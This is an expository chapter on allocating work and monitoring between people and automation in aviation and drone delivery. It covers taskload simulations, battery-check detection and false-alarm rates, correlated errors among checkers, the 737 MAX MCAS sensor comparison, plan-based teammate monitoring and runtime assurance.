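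Designers have long assigned tasks by asking whether people or machines are better at each one, but this comparison cannot show whether an agent will keep up when several tasks fall due at once. An agent that can do each task alone may still fail then. Fire stations plan for such peaks by keeping enough crew for a fire, although the crew is idle for much of the day. Automation often lowers a person's average workload but adds short peaks. If a controller changes an airliner's route, for example, the crew may have to reprogram the flight computer while answering the controller and finding new charts. In the drone delivery, a storm could require the pilot to check a detour, an updated traffic plan and a different landing site within the same minute.

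Quiet periods between peaks also cause trouble, because people with little to do lose track of the process they are supposed to oversee. This often happens when designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to a person. The remaining tasks may be only loosely related, and they often include watching the machine.

Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies* reports on a NASA-funded project, completed in 2010, that developed ways to measure such problems. Even with the simplest measure of taskload, which counts every action as one, the load does not rise or fall in proportion to the number of functions assigned. If a pilot already reads the airspeed for one function, a second function that uses the same reading adds little work. Removing a function may also save little work, because the pilot may then have to look up information that performing the function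 used to provide.

Another measure is the share of functions that belong entirely to one agent. Johnson compares two ways of dividing the same 21 functions between a pilot and the automation. In one, 14 functions (67%) belong entirely to one agent, and in the other, 15 (71%) do. A higher share means the two agents have fewer functions to coordinate. The percentage depends on how the analyst divided the work into functions, so it is useful only for comparing allocations within the same model.

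The project used the Work Models that Compute framework to test its measures on an airliner descending to land. It divided the work between the pilot and the automation in four ways, called "highly automated", "mostly automated", "mixed" and "mostly manual". In the mixed version, the pilot used both the flight computer's keypad and the autopilot's control panel. In the highly automated version, which was not yet in use, air traffic instructions went by data link directly into the flight computer, while the pilot set the flaps, landing gear and speed brakes and ran the checklists. No one had explicitly assigned the pilot to monitor the automation, but the concept relied on the pilot to check that the automation was following the right instructions and could meet them.

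The researchers tested each of the four allocations in four scenarios: a normal descent, a late instruction to descend, an unexpected change of route and an unexpected tailwind. They also varied how far ahead the simulated pilot planned and how many actions the pilot could handle at once, with three settings for each, which gave 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. They counted the monitoring that mismatches caused separately from the monitoring a pilot would do anyway.

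The limit on simultaneous actions makes the model more realistic than one with perfect agents. When the simulated pilot reaches the limit, lower-priority actions wait or stop halfway. Monitoring is likely to be one of them if nothing seems wrong. Johnson warns that an unexpected instruction may leave too little time for allocations that require extensive reprogramming. The pilot might then have to fly the new route by simpler means while the computer still holds the old one.

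Ijtsma and colleagues applied the same framework to pilots and a controller. They simulated three aircraft approaching Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport in two streams that later merged, and could have one aircraft ask to land first, as a medical flight might. The work consisted of eight blocks, including speed control and descent management. The researchers tested all 25 combinations of five ways to divide authority between air and ground and five ways to divide responsibility. As in the Columbus study, the simulation added a monitoring action at every mismatch.

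An agent's total load, meaning its own actions plus its monitoring, depended more on who had responsibility than on who had authority. The counting rule helps explain this. If a controller hands an action to a pilot but remains responsible for it, the controller has one fewer action to perform and one more monitoring action. The controller's total stays the same, and the team's rises by one. The controller's load falls only if responsibility also passes to the pilot.

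Agents needed to exchange the most information for the work itself when air and ground had roughly equal shares of authority, because each side then depended on values the other had set. A designer who divides the work evenly may therefore fill the radio channel. The information needed for monitoring rose with the number of mismatches.

Totals also hide peaks in workload. In one combination, the controller's load was high between 350 and 480 seconds into the run, and heavy monitoring began at about 100, 180 and 480 seconds. However, the monitoring actions were placeholders that happened instantly and without error. Real checks can take anywhere from a glance to several minutes, so the study can show when checks would accumulate but not whether a controller could keep up with them. Its main use is to reject poor allocations early. *Modeling the monitoring inherent within aviation function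 allocations* (Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2016) presents the method as a way to compare many variants during design.

### Checking the outcome or the reasoning

Whoever assigns a monitoring task must also specify what the checker examines. One option is to check the outcome. When the drone's software picks a detour around a storm, for example, the pilot can look at the new route on a map and judge whether it avoids the storm and reaches the house. This check is quick, but the pilot must know enough about such flights to recognise a bad route.

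The pilot could also examine how the software arrived at the route, checking how old the weather data was, what wind and battery capacity the software assumed, whether it calculated the energy correctly, and whether the motors then carried out the command. This would repeat much of the software's work and require most of its data, but it might reveal that a sensible-looking route depends on a battery capacity measured a year ago.

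Checks on inputs and checks on outcomes also differ in timing. A pilot who checks a battery's history before take-off has time to replace a weak one, but the outcome of using it may not show until the drone runs short of energy halfway home. An outcome check works best when a bad result shows quickly and somebody can still undo it. If the result appears late or is permanent, the checker needs to examine the inputs.

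The Penn State study of the degraded drone battery included three forms of monitoring, called basic, full and extended. Neogi and colleagues do not define these forms in their summary, so a designer cannot tell from the names alone what a checker has to examine. According to the summary, monitoring increased the agents' taskload and the information they had to exchange, and none of the forms detected the bad battery perfectly.

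"Check the battery" could mean reading the charge, confirming the serial number or calculating the energy needed for the whole flight, and each of these requires different information. A designer can avoid this ambiguity by specifying what the checker should compare with what.

### Arranging the check

The agents also need to know when the check takes place and whether the work stops for it. The table compares four arrangements.

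| Arrangement | Example from the delivery | What it can catch | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent parallel watching | The pilot follows the drone's track on a screen | Visible problems while they develop, including some nobody predicted | The drone does not wait, but the pilot has to keep watching |
| Call and response | The pilot asks "Battery locked?" and the loader looks and answers | Skipped steps and misunderstandings, before the work continues | Both people must be free at the same time |
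| Command, then confirm | The pilot orders a test hover, does something else, and then checks the result | A wrong or incomplete result, after the action | The drone waits if it needs the confirmation before its next step |
| Clearance that blocks the next step | The drone cannot take off until the traffic service provider releases it | An unsafe condition that the checker can see before the step begins | The drone waits for every release, even when nothing is wrong |

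Suppose a departure has four automated steps of 30 seconds each, and a supervisor needs 15 seconds to confirm a result. If the supervisor watches throughout, the departure takes 120 seconds and the supervisor is busy the whole time. If the supervisor confirms each step before the next begins, the departure takes 4 × (30 + 15) = 180 seconds, but the supervisor is busy for only 60. If the supervisor confirms only once, at the end, the departure takes 135 seconds and the supervisor is busy for 15, but an error in the first step would go unnoticed for at least 90 seconds after that step ends.

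These sums are correct only if the supervisor is always free when a step ends. If other work delays each of the four confirmations by 40 seconds, the departure takes 340 seconds instead of 180. Nearly half of that time is waiting, which a list of task times would not include.

The best evidence on these delays comes from spaceflight. Researchers working for NASA simulated astronauts and robots repairing the outside of a spacecraft. When an astronaut controlled a robot by hand and monitored it continuously, the mission took 86 minutes. When the astronaut instead gave the robot a command, went back to inspecting the spacecraft, and confirmed the result later, the mission took 63 minutes and the agents needed 13% fewer exchanges of information. Only part of the saving came from the change in monitoring, because the astronaut also no longer had to steer the robot.

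A monitor can be too far away to check actions as they happen. Mission control on the ground was responsible for another robot in the same simulation, but a ten-second communication delay made real-time monitoring impractical, so ground staff could only confirm each action after it ended. A remote pilot with a slow command link has a milder version of this problem, because the picture is already out of date when it reaches the screen.

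Supervision can even take more time than the automation saves. IJtsma (2019), in *Computational simulation of adaptation of work strategies in human-robot teams*, modelled teams in space operations, including the work of coordinating them. Astronauts could spend more time on spacewalk tasks with robots than if they did the work themselves, because they had to monitor the outcomes of the robots' actions. A drone delivery company should likewise count supervision when it estimates how much labour automation will save.

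Call and response works only if the person answering checks first. A loader can say "locked" from habit, without looking at the latch. But the call does at least give the loader a definite moment to look, which silent watching does not.

A check is hard to skip when the next step can't happen without it. An airliner may not take off until the controller clears it, and the controller first looks at the runway and the traffic. Johnson describes a similar block in the cockpit, where the pilot must enter every cleared altitude on the autopilot's control panel and the automation will not descend below that altitude. This takes little extra time, since the pilot can enter the altitude before the aircraft gets there. It works only if somebody enters the right altitude, which the crew at Stansted had not done.

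A blocking check before departure is usually worth the delay, because a drone can wait safely on its pad and a take-off with too little energy is hard to correct. In flight, the aircraft keeps moving and using energy while it waits for approval, as Vista did in the Dallas simulation, so the designer may do better to let the software act within limits agreed beforehand and have the pilot confirm afterwards. If the pilot must approve an action first, the procedure also has to state what the aircraft will do when no answer comes.

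### Machines that ask for help

All these arrangements take up a person's attention. In her 2026 talk, Amy Pritchett argued that aviation should reduce the need for constant supervision by building machines that recognise their limits. According to Brinkmann's report on the talk, Pritchett compared such a machine to an "autonomous subordinate", an employee who can take on a job, work without constant supervision and know when to call for help. In her view, current designs leave people waiting for something to go wrong and then require them to take over in time.

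Part of her case is that people are bad at this kind of waiting. According to Aerospace America, she cited a 1951 report by the US National Research Council for the claim that "human operators are poor monitors". Neogi and colleagues read the same report more narrowly. They write that it called people poor *passive* monitors, and that designers should distinguish a fixed limit of human attention from the effects of a badly designed task or display. On this reading, a pilot who monitors poorly when watching a quiet screen may monitor well when required to question the loader or confirm a result.

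Brinkmann also reports Pritchett's warning that pilots who only monitor may lose the flying skills they would need when the automation fails. She would rather have machines tune the radios, run routine system checks and report anything that looks wrong, while pilots stay involved in flying. This division of work suits an air taxi with a pilot aboard better than a delivery drone, whose remote pilot may never steer by hand. The remote pilot instead needs practice choosing diversions and landing sites.

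More capable machines will not remove the need for such teamwork. *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination* (IJtsma and Hargis, 2025) cites studies of robots in changing, unstructured surroundings, where the need for cooperative skills grew as the robots became more advanced. A drone that can handle more situations alone will reach its limits less often, but when it does, its pilot will have had less warning and less practice.

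A request for help is most useful when the machine can measure the limit it is approaching. Sun and Fleming's air taxi, for example, can measure the battery level and crosswind that restrict its descent angle, so its software could alert the pilot as either value neared its limit. It could also report a sensor reading that makes no physical sense. These modest abilities would save a person from watching several gauges that read normal on nearly every flight.

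A machine cannot request help with a problem it does not detect. The delivery drone's software measures a normal voltage on the pad, but that measurement does not show that the battery will drain too fast under a heavy parcel. The computers of the Malaysia Airlines 777 treated a faulty accelerometer's readings as valid. In both cases, detecting the problem requires a person or another system with information the machine does not have. Software can partly check its teammates in this way, but it too needs a source that does not share the original error.

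Requests also have to come early. If a pilot needs 25 seconds to understand the problem and 10 to act, and the drone needs 15 to respond, the software must send its request at least 50 seconds before harm would occur, when the flight may still look normal. The earlier the software sends requests, the more often it will interrupt the pilot over a problem that would have resolved itself. Johnson treats interruptions as a problem in themselves and suggests counting how often automation interrupts a pilot's checklists and briefings.

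The pilot remains responsible for a flight even if software designed to request human input fails to do so when it should. An operator who wants pilots to stop monitoring a function therefore needs evidence of how often this happens. Neither report of the talk describes a trial that measured it.

Until such evidence exists, designers have good reason to use requests to cover the limits a machine can measure and to keep a separate check for the rest. In the drone delivery, the software could report a headwind that is draining the battery faster than planned. Someone would still have to compare the battery's age, the parcel's weight and the lengthened route before take-off.

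## Choosing what each checker sees and when it looks

An agent that has the battery's age, the parcel's weight and the route's length can compare them with simple arithmetic. In the drone delivery, three different agents hold these figures, and the route may still change a minute before take-off. A checker who looks too early has to guess some of the figures, but waiting too long risks finding the problem after the spare batteries have gone back to the store.

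### One bad battery in a day of deliveries

Amy Pritchett's research group at Penn State studied this problem in its simulation of the degraded battery, which ran on the Work Models that Compute framework. The simulated company delivers cookies with five small electric drones, one of which has the degraded battery. In one day, the drones fly 30 missions of two flights each, so each drone averages 12 flights.

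Neogi and colleagues varied which agents held which information and when the monitoring took place. Slides they presented with their 2025 paper plot the results for eight combinations. The labels pair three parts of the work (maintenance, the request for permission to fly, and flight dynamics) with ways of distributing information that are numbered but not described. A designer therefore can't tell from the plot whether, for example, the remote pilot or the fleet operator should hold the battery's repair history.

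No form of monitoring was perfect. Neogi and colleagues report that accuracy varied significantly with how information was distributed and when the check took place. Their slides attribute this to agents having different knowledge and information and looking at different times. Agents with the same information may still differ in knowledge. For example, a loader and a battery engineer may read the same voltage, but only the engineer may know that it is odd for a battery of that age.

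Neogi and colleagues describe the obstacles to perfect monitoring as theoretical, so hiring more careful checkers would not remove them. The study covered only one fault in one simulated company, so it supports the claim that information and timing affect accuracy better than it supports any ranking of the eight combinations. The published summary is not an outside review, because Natasha Neogi and Jon Holbrook, who helped write it, had been NASA's technical monitors for the grant behind Villa and Pritchett's modelling work (*Computational Modeling of Monitoring within Human-Autonomy Teams with Distributed Information*, 2022).

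### What counts as catching the problem

The slides plot the *detection rate*, the share of real problems that a check flags, against the *false alarm rate*, the share of sound cases that it flags. An analyst needs both rates, because a pilot who stopped every drone would detect every bad battery but have a false alarm rate of 100%.

Both rates also depend on what the analyst counts as a problem. The plotted results count a problem when the drone "does NOT have enough battery to finish mission". Neogi and colleagues describe this as comparing the check with an operational objective. The alternative is an idealised model of how the process should run.

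A hypothetical day of flights shows how much the choice can change the score. One drone flies six missions on a battery that has been weak since the morning, but only the sixth mission needs more energy than the battery holds. The remote pilot flags the battery before the fourth, fifth and sixth missions. The other four drones fly 24 missions in total on healthy batteries, and the pilot flags none of them.

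| What counts as a problem | Problems in 30 missions | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little energy for this mission | 1 | 1 of 1 (100%) | 2 of 29 (7%) |
| A battery below its normal capacity | 6 | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0 of 24 (0%) |

The pilot did the same thing in both rows. An operator deciding whether a particular flight may leave should use the first criterion, and one who wants to know how soon the team finds worn batteries should use the second, under which the two "false alarms" count as early warnings. In the first row, two of the three alerts are false even though the false alarm rate is only 7%, because real problems are rare.

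### Why the charge reading is not enough

A battery gauge displays an estimate, unlike a fuel gauge, which measures something a pilot can nearly see. *On-board Battery Monitoring and Prognostics for Electric-Propulsion Aircraft* (2018) notes that a battery's remaining power does not fall in a straight line and that nobody can measure it directly. Quach and colleagues, who tested a battery prediction system on a small unmanned electric aircraft, add that total capacity is also hard to estimate. If the software uses the wrong capacity, it will miscalculate the remaining energy even when the charge percentage is correct.

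Even a correct estimate of the energy in the battery is not enough to tell whether the drone can fly its mission. The figures below are invented. A new battery holds 400 watt-hours (Wh), and the gauge reads 90% in every row. The customer lives 7.2 km away, and the drone flies at 20 metres per second through the air. It draws 1,200 watts with a light parcel, 1,500 with a heavy one and 900 when it flies home empty. Climbs and landings use 40 Wh, and the operator keeps 50 Wh in reserve.

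| Conditions, each added to the row above | Energy available | Energy needed, with reserve | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| New battery, light parcel, no wind | 360 Wh | 300 Wh | +60 Wh |
| Heavy parcel | 360 Wh | 330 Wh | +30 Wh |
| Wind of 5 metres per second against the drone on the way out | 360 Wh | 362 Wh | −2 Wh |
| Battery that holds only 80% of its original capacity | 288 Wh | 362 Wh | −74 Wh |
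| Cold that makes another tenth of the energy unavailable | 259 Wh | 362 Wh | −103 Wh |

The wind increases the energy needed for the round trip because the drone spends more extra time flying into it than it saves on the way back, and it carries the parcel during the slow part. In the fourth row, the drone would use its whole reserve and still be 24 Wh short, which is about a minute and a half of flying.

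A pilot who sees only the battery percentage can't solve this by setting a stricter limit. Suppose drone A, with the worn battery, the heavy parcel and the headwind, is at 95%. It has 304 Wh and needs 362 Wh. Drone B, with a new battery, a light parcel and no wind, is at 85%. It has 340 Wh and needs 300 Wh. Any minimum charge that stops A also stops B, so even an attentive pilot using such a limit will either miss A's shortfall or stop B unnecessarily.

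A display of the margin would let a pilot tell the two drones apart at once, since A has −58 Wh and B has +40 Wh. But the margin can be wrong if any figure used to calculate it is wrong, and a pilot who sees only "+40" can't notice that someone entered the wrong parcel weight. The display should therefore also show the capacity, weight, wind and route that the software used, and when each was last updated.

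A pilot can use only a limited amount of this. Brinkmann quotes Pritchett's view that automation should be explainable "in operationally relevant ways to a busy pilot or controller", so that they can monitor it easily and quickly. By that standard, "heavy parcel: 30 Wh more than usual" is a better explanation than a description of the estimation algorithm.

The pilot also needs to know how far the estimate could be wrong. Bole and colleagues argue that a battery prediction with substantial uncertainty can still be very useful if the software expresses it as a range or a probability distribution. If the predicted margin is 30 Wh, the pilot has reason to fly when the estimate could be off by 10 Wh, but reason to charge for longer or carry a lighter parcel when it could be off by 60 Wh.

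### Checking during charging or just before take-off

A checker at the charging rack has to predict much of what a checker on the pad can look up, because the battery is still charging and the operator may not have assigned it a parcel. The readings can also be misleading. A battery's voltage is higher on the charger than at rest, and a battery that has lost capacity fills sooner than a sound one at the same charging current, so the worst battery on the rack may be the first to look ready.

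A battery's voltage drops under load when the motors start, and a worn battery's voltage usually drops further. A short test hover can expose a weakness that did not appear on the charger, but by then the drone is already on the pad with a parcel attached.

| When the checker looks | What the checker can know | What the team can still do |
|---|---|---|
| After the previous flight | How much energy the flight used, compared with the prediction | Take the battery out of service |
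| During charging | How much energy the battery has accepted, its age and its likely final charge | Change the battery or give the drone a shorter mission |
| On the pad | The final charge, weighed parcel, current wind and agreed route | Delay, lighten the load or cancel |
| In flight | How fast the drone is actually using energy | Turn back, divert or land |

Checking early causes both false alarms and missed problems. Suppose a battery will hold 340 Wh at departure and its next mission will need between 300 and 362 Wh, depending on the parcel's weight and the wind, which are not yet known. A checker that plans for the worst case will raise false alarms on light deliveries, while one that plans for the average case will approve some heavy deliveries that need more energy than the battery holds.

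It makes more sense to ask a different question at each point. During charging, the fleet operator can check whether the battery still has its recorded capacity. On the pad, the remote pilot can check whether it holds enough energy for this flight. An analyst should score the fleet operator's check against the idealised-model criterion and the remote pilot's check against the operational criterion.

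The result of the pilot's check on the pad also goes out of date. If the traffic service provider adds 2 km to the outward route after the check, the drone needs about 33 Wh more with a light parcel and no wind, which is over half of the 60 Wh margin in the first row of the energy table. The operator can set rules for repeating the check, such as after any change of route, parcel or battery, or after ten minutes of waiting. Without such a rule, the display may keep showing an approval for a flight that has since changed.

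### Four lessons about checks and workload

Neogi and colleagues draw four lessons from the Penn State simulation, and only one of them is about accuracy:

1. **Coordination.** Agents can choose when to do some tasks, but others have to happen at a particular moment. Agents therefore need a way to communicate and to interrupt each other's work.
2. **Making sure that monitoring happens.** Delaying the work itself has immediate consequences, while a missed check usually goes unnoticed if all is well. Airline crew resource management explicitly requires monitoring for this reason, and new operations may need something similar.
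3. **Effort and information.** Monitoring takes both. When taskload rises, agents may delay a check past the point at which it could have helped.
4. **Imperfect accuracy.** How well monitoring works varies with who holds which information and with the standard the analyst uses to score it.

An example illustrates the third lesson. A drone will leave in 60 seconds, and its battery check takes 20. Before the pilot begins the check, two urgent tasks arrive for other drones, each taking 25 seconds. The pilot finishes the check after 70 seconds, when the drone has been in the air for ten. The pilot has not skipped anything, but it is too late for the easy fix of changing the battery before takeoff. A designer could hold the drone on the pad until the check is finished or move the check to a quieter time.

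Some of these lessons are better supported than others. The simulation can show that checks conflict with other work, given the tasks and priorities in the model, but not how often real pilots would postpone them. The comparison with crew resource management comes from airline experience, where the colleague who might notice a missed check sits half a metre away, so it may apply less well to distributed teams.

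### When two checkers miss the same problem

Adding a second checker can reduce the number of problems that go unnoticed. If each of two checkers misses 10% of problems, and the misses are independent (one checker missing a problem doesn't change the other's chance of missing it), both will miss 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of problems.

Checkers in the same team rarely miss problems independently. If two checkers each miss 100 of 1,000 problems, and 30% of those misses have a shared cause, the same 30 problems get past both. Each checker also misses 70 of the other 970, and about five of these will overlap by chance. In total, about 35 of the 1,000 problems, or 3.5%, get past both checkers.

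| Checkers | Share of each one's misses with a common cause | Problems that all miss, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One | – | 100 |
| Two | None | 10 |
| Two | 10% | 18 |
| Two | 30% | 35 |
| Three | 30%, common to all three | 30 |

A third checker who shares the same weakness barely helps, because the 30 shared misses remain. Reducing the shared part from 30% to 10% of misses helps more than adding that checker. These figures are illustrative, and a real operator would have trouble measuring the shared part, because problems that every checker misses are the least likely to be recorded.

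In the delivery, a shared cause of error may be hard to see on an organisation chart. The remote pilot and the fleet operator could sit in different cities and use different screens that both take the battery's capacity from the same outdated database. Two energy calculations may use the same mistaken assumption about cold weather. People can also pass on an error, because a pilot who sees the fleet operator's green tick before looking at the figures may check them less carefully.

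The arithmetic assumes that either checker can stop the flight, which increases false alarms. If each checker independently flags 5% of sound flights by mistake, together they will stop almost 10%. Requiring both to agree would cut false stops to 0.25%, but the pair would then let 19% of real problems through, even if their misses were fully independent. Before take-off, operators usually have good reason to accept the extra delays from false alarms, but a false alarm in flight may cause an unnecessary diversion, which has its own risks.

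Neogi and colleagues make the same point about engineering: "Design assurance will keep you happy, but dissimilarity will keep you alive." Design assurance means showing, through a disciplined process, that a system meets its requirements. It makes errors less likely, but two copies of the same system will share any error that remains. A backup that works differently is less likely to fail because of that error.

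### Two sensors and no comparison on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had two sensors for its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. An automatic system called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could push the nose down when the measured angle was too high. The original version of MCAS used only one of the two sensors on any one flight.

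In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX took off with a sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS acted on the false reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019 after another false reading. The two accidents killed 346 people. Aerospace America reported that the FAA grounded the aircraft over a design flaw involving MCAS.

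The second sensor was a separate source of information, but MCAS did not compare its readings with those of the first. Even a crude comparison would have detected the 21-degree difference. The revised software compares the two readings and keeps MCAS from acting when they disagree. It doesn't need to determine which sensor is right, because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

A delivery drone in flight can't stop using its battery while someone investigates why two estimates of its remaining energy disagree. The designer has to decide beforehand what the drone will do in that case, for example fly to the nearest landing site it can reach if the lower estimate is correct.

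The pilots were also supposed to be a check on MCAS, since they could counteract it and switch off the electric motor that moved the tail surface. But crews do not always react to a failure as designers expect. After the accidents, according to Neogi and colleagues, authorities asked two committees of the standards body SAE, one for development assurance and one for human factors, to address how safety assessments treat human behaviour. In 2025 the industry still had no well-established guide to validating assumptions about how crews will react, so a designer who lists "remote pilot notices" as the protection against a sensor error may have little evidence that the pilot will notice.

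### Separate sources and shared context

A checker that uses an independent source of information may lack the context to interpret it. Suppose a technician measures a battery's capacity at 320 Wh when the onboard software assumes 400 Wh. The measurement is valuable because it doesn't repeat the software's error, but the technician can't tell whether 320 Wh is enough without knowing the parcel's weight, the route and the wind. Flagging every worn battery would ground drones that could safely make short trips.

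Neogi and colleagues recommend that people who jointly supervise several aircraft have synchronised access to the same data sources. In their slides, they also warn engineers against treating one system model as a "single source of truth", because an error in it can cause several failures at once. This warning is about design models rather than operational data, so it doesn't contradict the recommendation. But it also applies to a shared flight database, because an error there would give every supervisor the same wrong information.

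One approach is to give every checker the same facts about the task but take the measurement most likely to be wrong from separate sources. Everyone in the delivery should use the same route, parcel weight and wind, because checking the energy needed for yesterday's route does not show whether the drone can fly today's. The battery's capacity should come from both the drone's software and a calculation based on charging. If the charger delivers 256 Wh while the battery goes from 10% to 90%, the full capacity is about 256 ÷ 0.8 = 320 Wh, ignoring charging losses. This calculation does not use the capacity stored in the software, so it can reveal that the stored figure is out of date. However, it still uses the gauge's percentages, and an error in those would affect both estimates.

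The shared facts then need their own check. If the order form gives the wrong parcel weight, every agent will calculate the same wrong margin, so comparing their answers won't reveal the error. An inexpensive scale on the pad would catch it.

Healthcare researchers call the human side of such arrangements *collaborative cross-checking*. At least two people or groups with different perspectives examine each other's assumptions or actions to judge whether they are valid. The researchers described three healthcare incidents in which these checks played a key role and examined the strategy's limits. They concluded that it can expose a mistaken assessment or action soon enough to limit or prevent harm. The three incidents illustrate how cross-checking works, but we can't tell from them how often it succeeds. Hospital staff can also usually discuss a problem more easily than a pilot and a loader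 connected by radio.

Cross-checking differs from doing the work twice because the checker has a different perspective. A pharmacist who questions a prescription has different training from the doctor and may have different records, whereas a second doctor who copies the dose from the same chart may confirm the first one's mistake. In the delivery example, if the pilot asks the fleet operator, "Is the battery all right?", a yes gives only the operator's conclusion. Asking what capacity the operator assumed and when anyone last measured it gives the pilot something to compare.

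Cross-checks can also stop working without anyone noticing. A radiotherapy accident at the Beatson Oncology Centre in Glasgow led to an official report in 2006. Researchers who later analysed the case thought the system was fragile partly because staff had too few effective opportunities to cross-check. These gaps were especially hard to recognise because the technology and procedures had recently changed. A drone operator could have the same problem if a software update changed how the gauge calculates its percentage. The loader would still read out "90%" and the pilot would still accept it, although the number would now mean something else.

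A designer could divide the battery check at the depot like this:

| Checker | When | Information | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet operator | During charging | Energy delivered by the charger | Measured capacity against the capacity in the battery's record |
| Landing-site operator | At loading | Scale reading and battery serial number | Parcel and battery against the order |
| Onboard software | In a test hover | Voltage with the motors running | Voltage against that of a sound battery under the same load |
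| Remote pilot | Just before release | Margin, the figures behind it and their age | Energy available against energy needed |

The pilot's check is the only one that can catch the combination of an old battery, a heavy parcel and a longer route. The fleet operator and the landing-site operator would have no reason to object to a worn battery that the records describe correctly. The software might flag the battery in the test hover, but a low voltage alone does not show whether it can complete this flight. Because the pilot's check depends on figures from the other three checkers, it offers little protection against an error they have all missed. The pilot has to repeat the last check if the route changes while the drone waits, and a replacement battery needs all four checks.

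## Using software as a checker and setting its alerts

A program can repeat the remote pilot's battery check every second of the flight, but someone must first decide which values it should compare and how large a difference justifies interrupting the pilot.

### Four comparisons

| Comparison | Example from the delivery | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft against flight plan | The drone is off its route or behind schedule | A drone that keeps exactly to an unsafe plan |
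| Sensor against sensor | The satellite position differs from the position a laser scanner gives | An error that both sensors share |
| Teammate against shared plan | Another operator's drone flies on when the agreed plan is to hold | A team that is following the wrong plan together |
| Controller output against a safety limit | The steering software commands a turn towards a radio mast | A hazard for which nobody set a limit |

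Each comparison needs a tolerance, because wind moves aircraft and no two sensors agree exactly. A drone 50 metres off its route is in little danger over farmland but could be destroyed beside a tower crane, so the tolerance should depend on context, some of which the flight plan can supply. Wilkins, Lee and Berry (2003), in *Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams*, described software that monitors teams of soldiers, vehicles and robots. They often had to tailor its checks to the task, because an event that ruins one plan may be harmless to another.

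### Checking a teammate against the shared plan

No sensor measures which plan a teammate is following. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) presents a way to infer the plan, developed after the programs piloting the simulated helicopters kept failing without detecting their failures. In one run, a scout and two attack helicopters were to fly to a waypoint, where the attackers would land while the scout flew ahead. One attacker's sensor did not register the waypoint, so that helicopter flew on with the scout. In another run, an attacker missed the radio message to rejoin the scout and stayed behind indefinitely.

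People watching the simulation usually noticed such failures quickly, because one attacker had landed and the other had not. In preliminary figures, more than 30% of the reported failures involved this kind of breakdown between team members.

The monitoring program uses a library of the team's plans. For each teammate, it marks every plan that fits the visible behaviour. For example, a landed attacker could be waiting at the waypoint or obeying an order from base to halt. A scout flying forward could be scouting ahead, as the waiting plan requires, or still flying the original route. The program then chooses one plan for each teammate and compares the choices. It reports a failure if two members seem to be following different plans where the whole team should share one.

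Choosing among the plans that fit the evidence is difficult. Kaminka and Tambe score each possible combination of plans by dividing the number of agents by the number of different plans. Three helicopters on one plan score 3, on two plans 1.5, and on three plans 1. A program that always picks the highest score assumes as much agreement as the evidence allows. It can miss a real split, but it never raises a false alarm, because if all the agents are following the same plan, full agreement is among the combinations that fit. A program that always picks the lowest score catches every split but raises false alarms.

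Kaminka and Tambe tested this on all eight combinations of helicopters that could miss the waypoint. The team split in six of them. In the other two, either all three helicopters detected the waypoint or none did.

| Who monitors, and how | Splits detected, out of 6 | False alarms in the 2 cases without a split |
|---|---|---|
| One attacker, assuming the most agreement | 4 | 0 |
| One attacker, assuming the least agreement | 6 | 2 |
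| All three helicopters, each assuming the most agreement | 6 | 0 |

A single monitor cannot always get both columns right. If a teammate behaves identically under two plans, the monitor receives the same evidence whether or not the team has split, so any fixed rule based only on the amount of agreement must be wrong in one of those situations. The monitor can run both rules and ask by radio when they give different answers. In this scenario, that reduced the cases that needed a radio check from eight to four.

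Several monitors do better than one because each compares the others' behaviour with its own plan, and those plans may differ. The attacker could not tell which plan the scout was following, since the scout flew forward under both, but the scout could tell whether the attackers had landed. Kaminka and Tambe call a team member a *key agent* for two plans if its behaviour visibly differs between them. They proved that if every pair of plans has a key agent and all members monitor the key agents, at least one member will detect any split between plans and nobody will raise a false alarm.

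Their answer to how much monitoring is enough is that each member watches the key agents and keeps one guess about each. In the helicopter team, however, every member was a key agent for some pair of plans, so every member had to be watched. The scout also detected all six splits by itself, which suggests that a single well-placed monitor may sometimes do as well as three. Distributing the work spares the designer from having to predict which position will be the right one.

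The proof assumes that a teammate's true plan is always among those the monitor considers, and that all members share every team plan. Air taxis from different companies may meet neither condition. Two plans may also look the same for part of a flight. In the Dallas simulation, for example, an aircraft that had lost its link would look the same to others until it turned, whether it was going to continue or divert. Kaminka and Tambe suggest finding such parts when designing the plans and requiring a message there. An aircraft without a link cannot send one, so its operator would have to share the lost-link plan beforehand.

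A check that detects a split in the team may not identify its cause. In one case, the scout's program correctly detected that the attackers were following a different plan, but inferred that base had ordered them to halt when the attackers had actually missed a message. The check also can't detect a lack of progress when the whole team is following the same plan, as when the scout never finds its target and all three helicopters keep waiting.

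A second experiment measured how far monitoring the surroundings can replace messages. Kaminka and Tambe switched off communications between players in about half the games played by simulated football teams they had built in 1997 and 1998. Both teams' defenders agreed on a new plan sooner with messages. The 1997 defenders took 6.8 time steps on average with messages and 57.5 without, while the 1998 defenders took 4.0 and 13.0. The newer players were better at monitoring the field, so they could often choose the right plan without being told.

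Inferring plans from behaviour is mainly useful when agents can't report what they are doing. Wilkins and Lee's group relied on reports instead, because their agents already sent their positions and the network could carry the traffic. Drones and air taxis that share flight plans through a traffic service provider are more like those agents. Inferring plans from an aircraft's track could serve as a second source, to detect when the aircraft is not doing what it reports.

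### Overriding a controller before it crosses a limit

When a monitor only raises alerts, someone else must fix the problem. *Runtime assurance* software watches a controller during operation and overrides it before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. This is attractive when engineers cannot fully verify the controller. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes work on runtime assurance for aircraft software that includes machine learning, which certification methods at the time could not handle.

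One way to build the override uses a *control barrier function*, a quantity *h* that is positive while the aircraft is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. For a circular forbidden zone of radius *R*, with the aircraft at distance *d* from the centre, *h* can be *d*² − *R*². The software allows only commands for which

*rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)*

where α is a function the designer chooses, with α(0) = 0. If α grows with *h*, the aircraft may approach quickly from far away but must approach more slowly as it gets closer. At the edge it may not approach at all. An aircraft that starts outside the zone and always satisfies the condition therefore stays outside.

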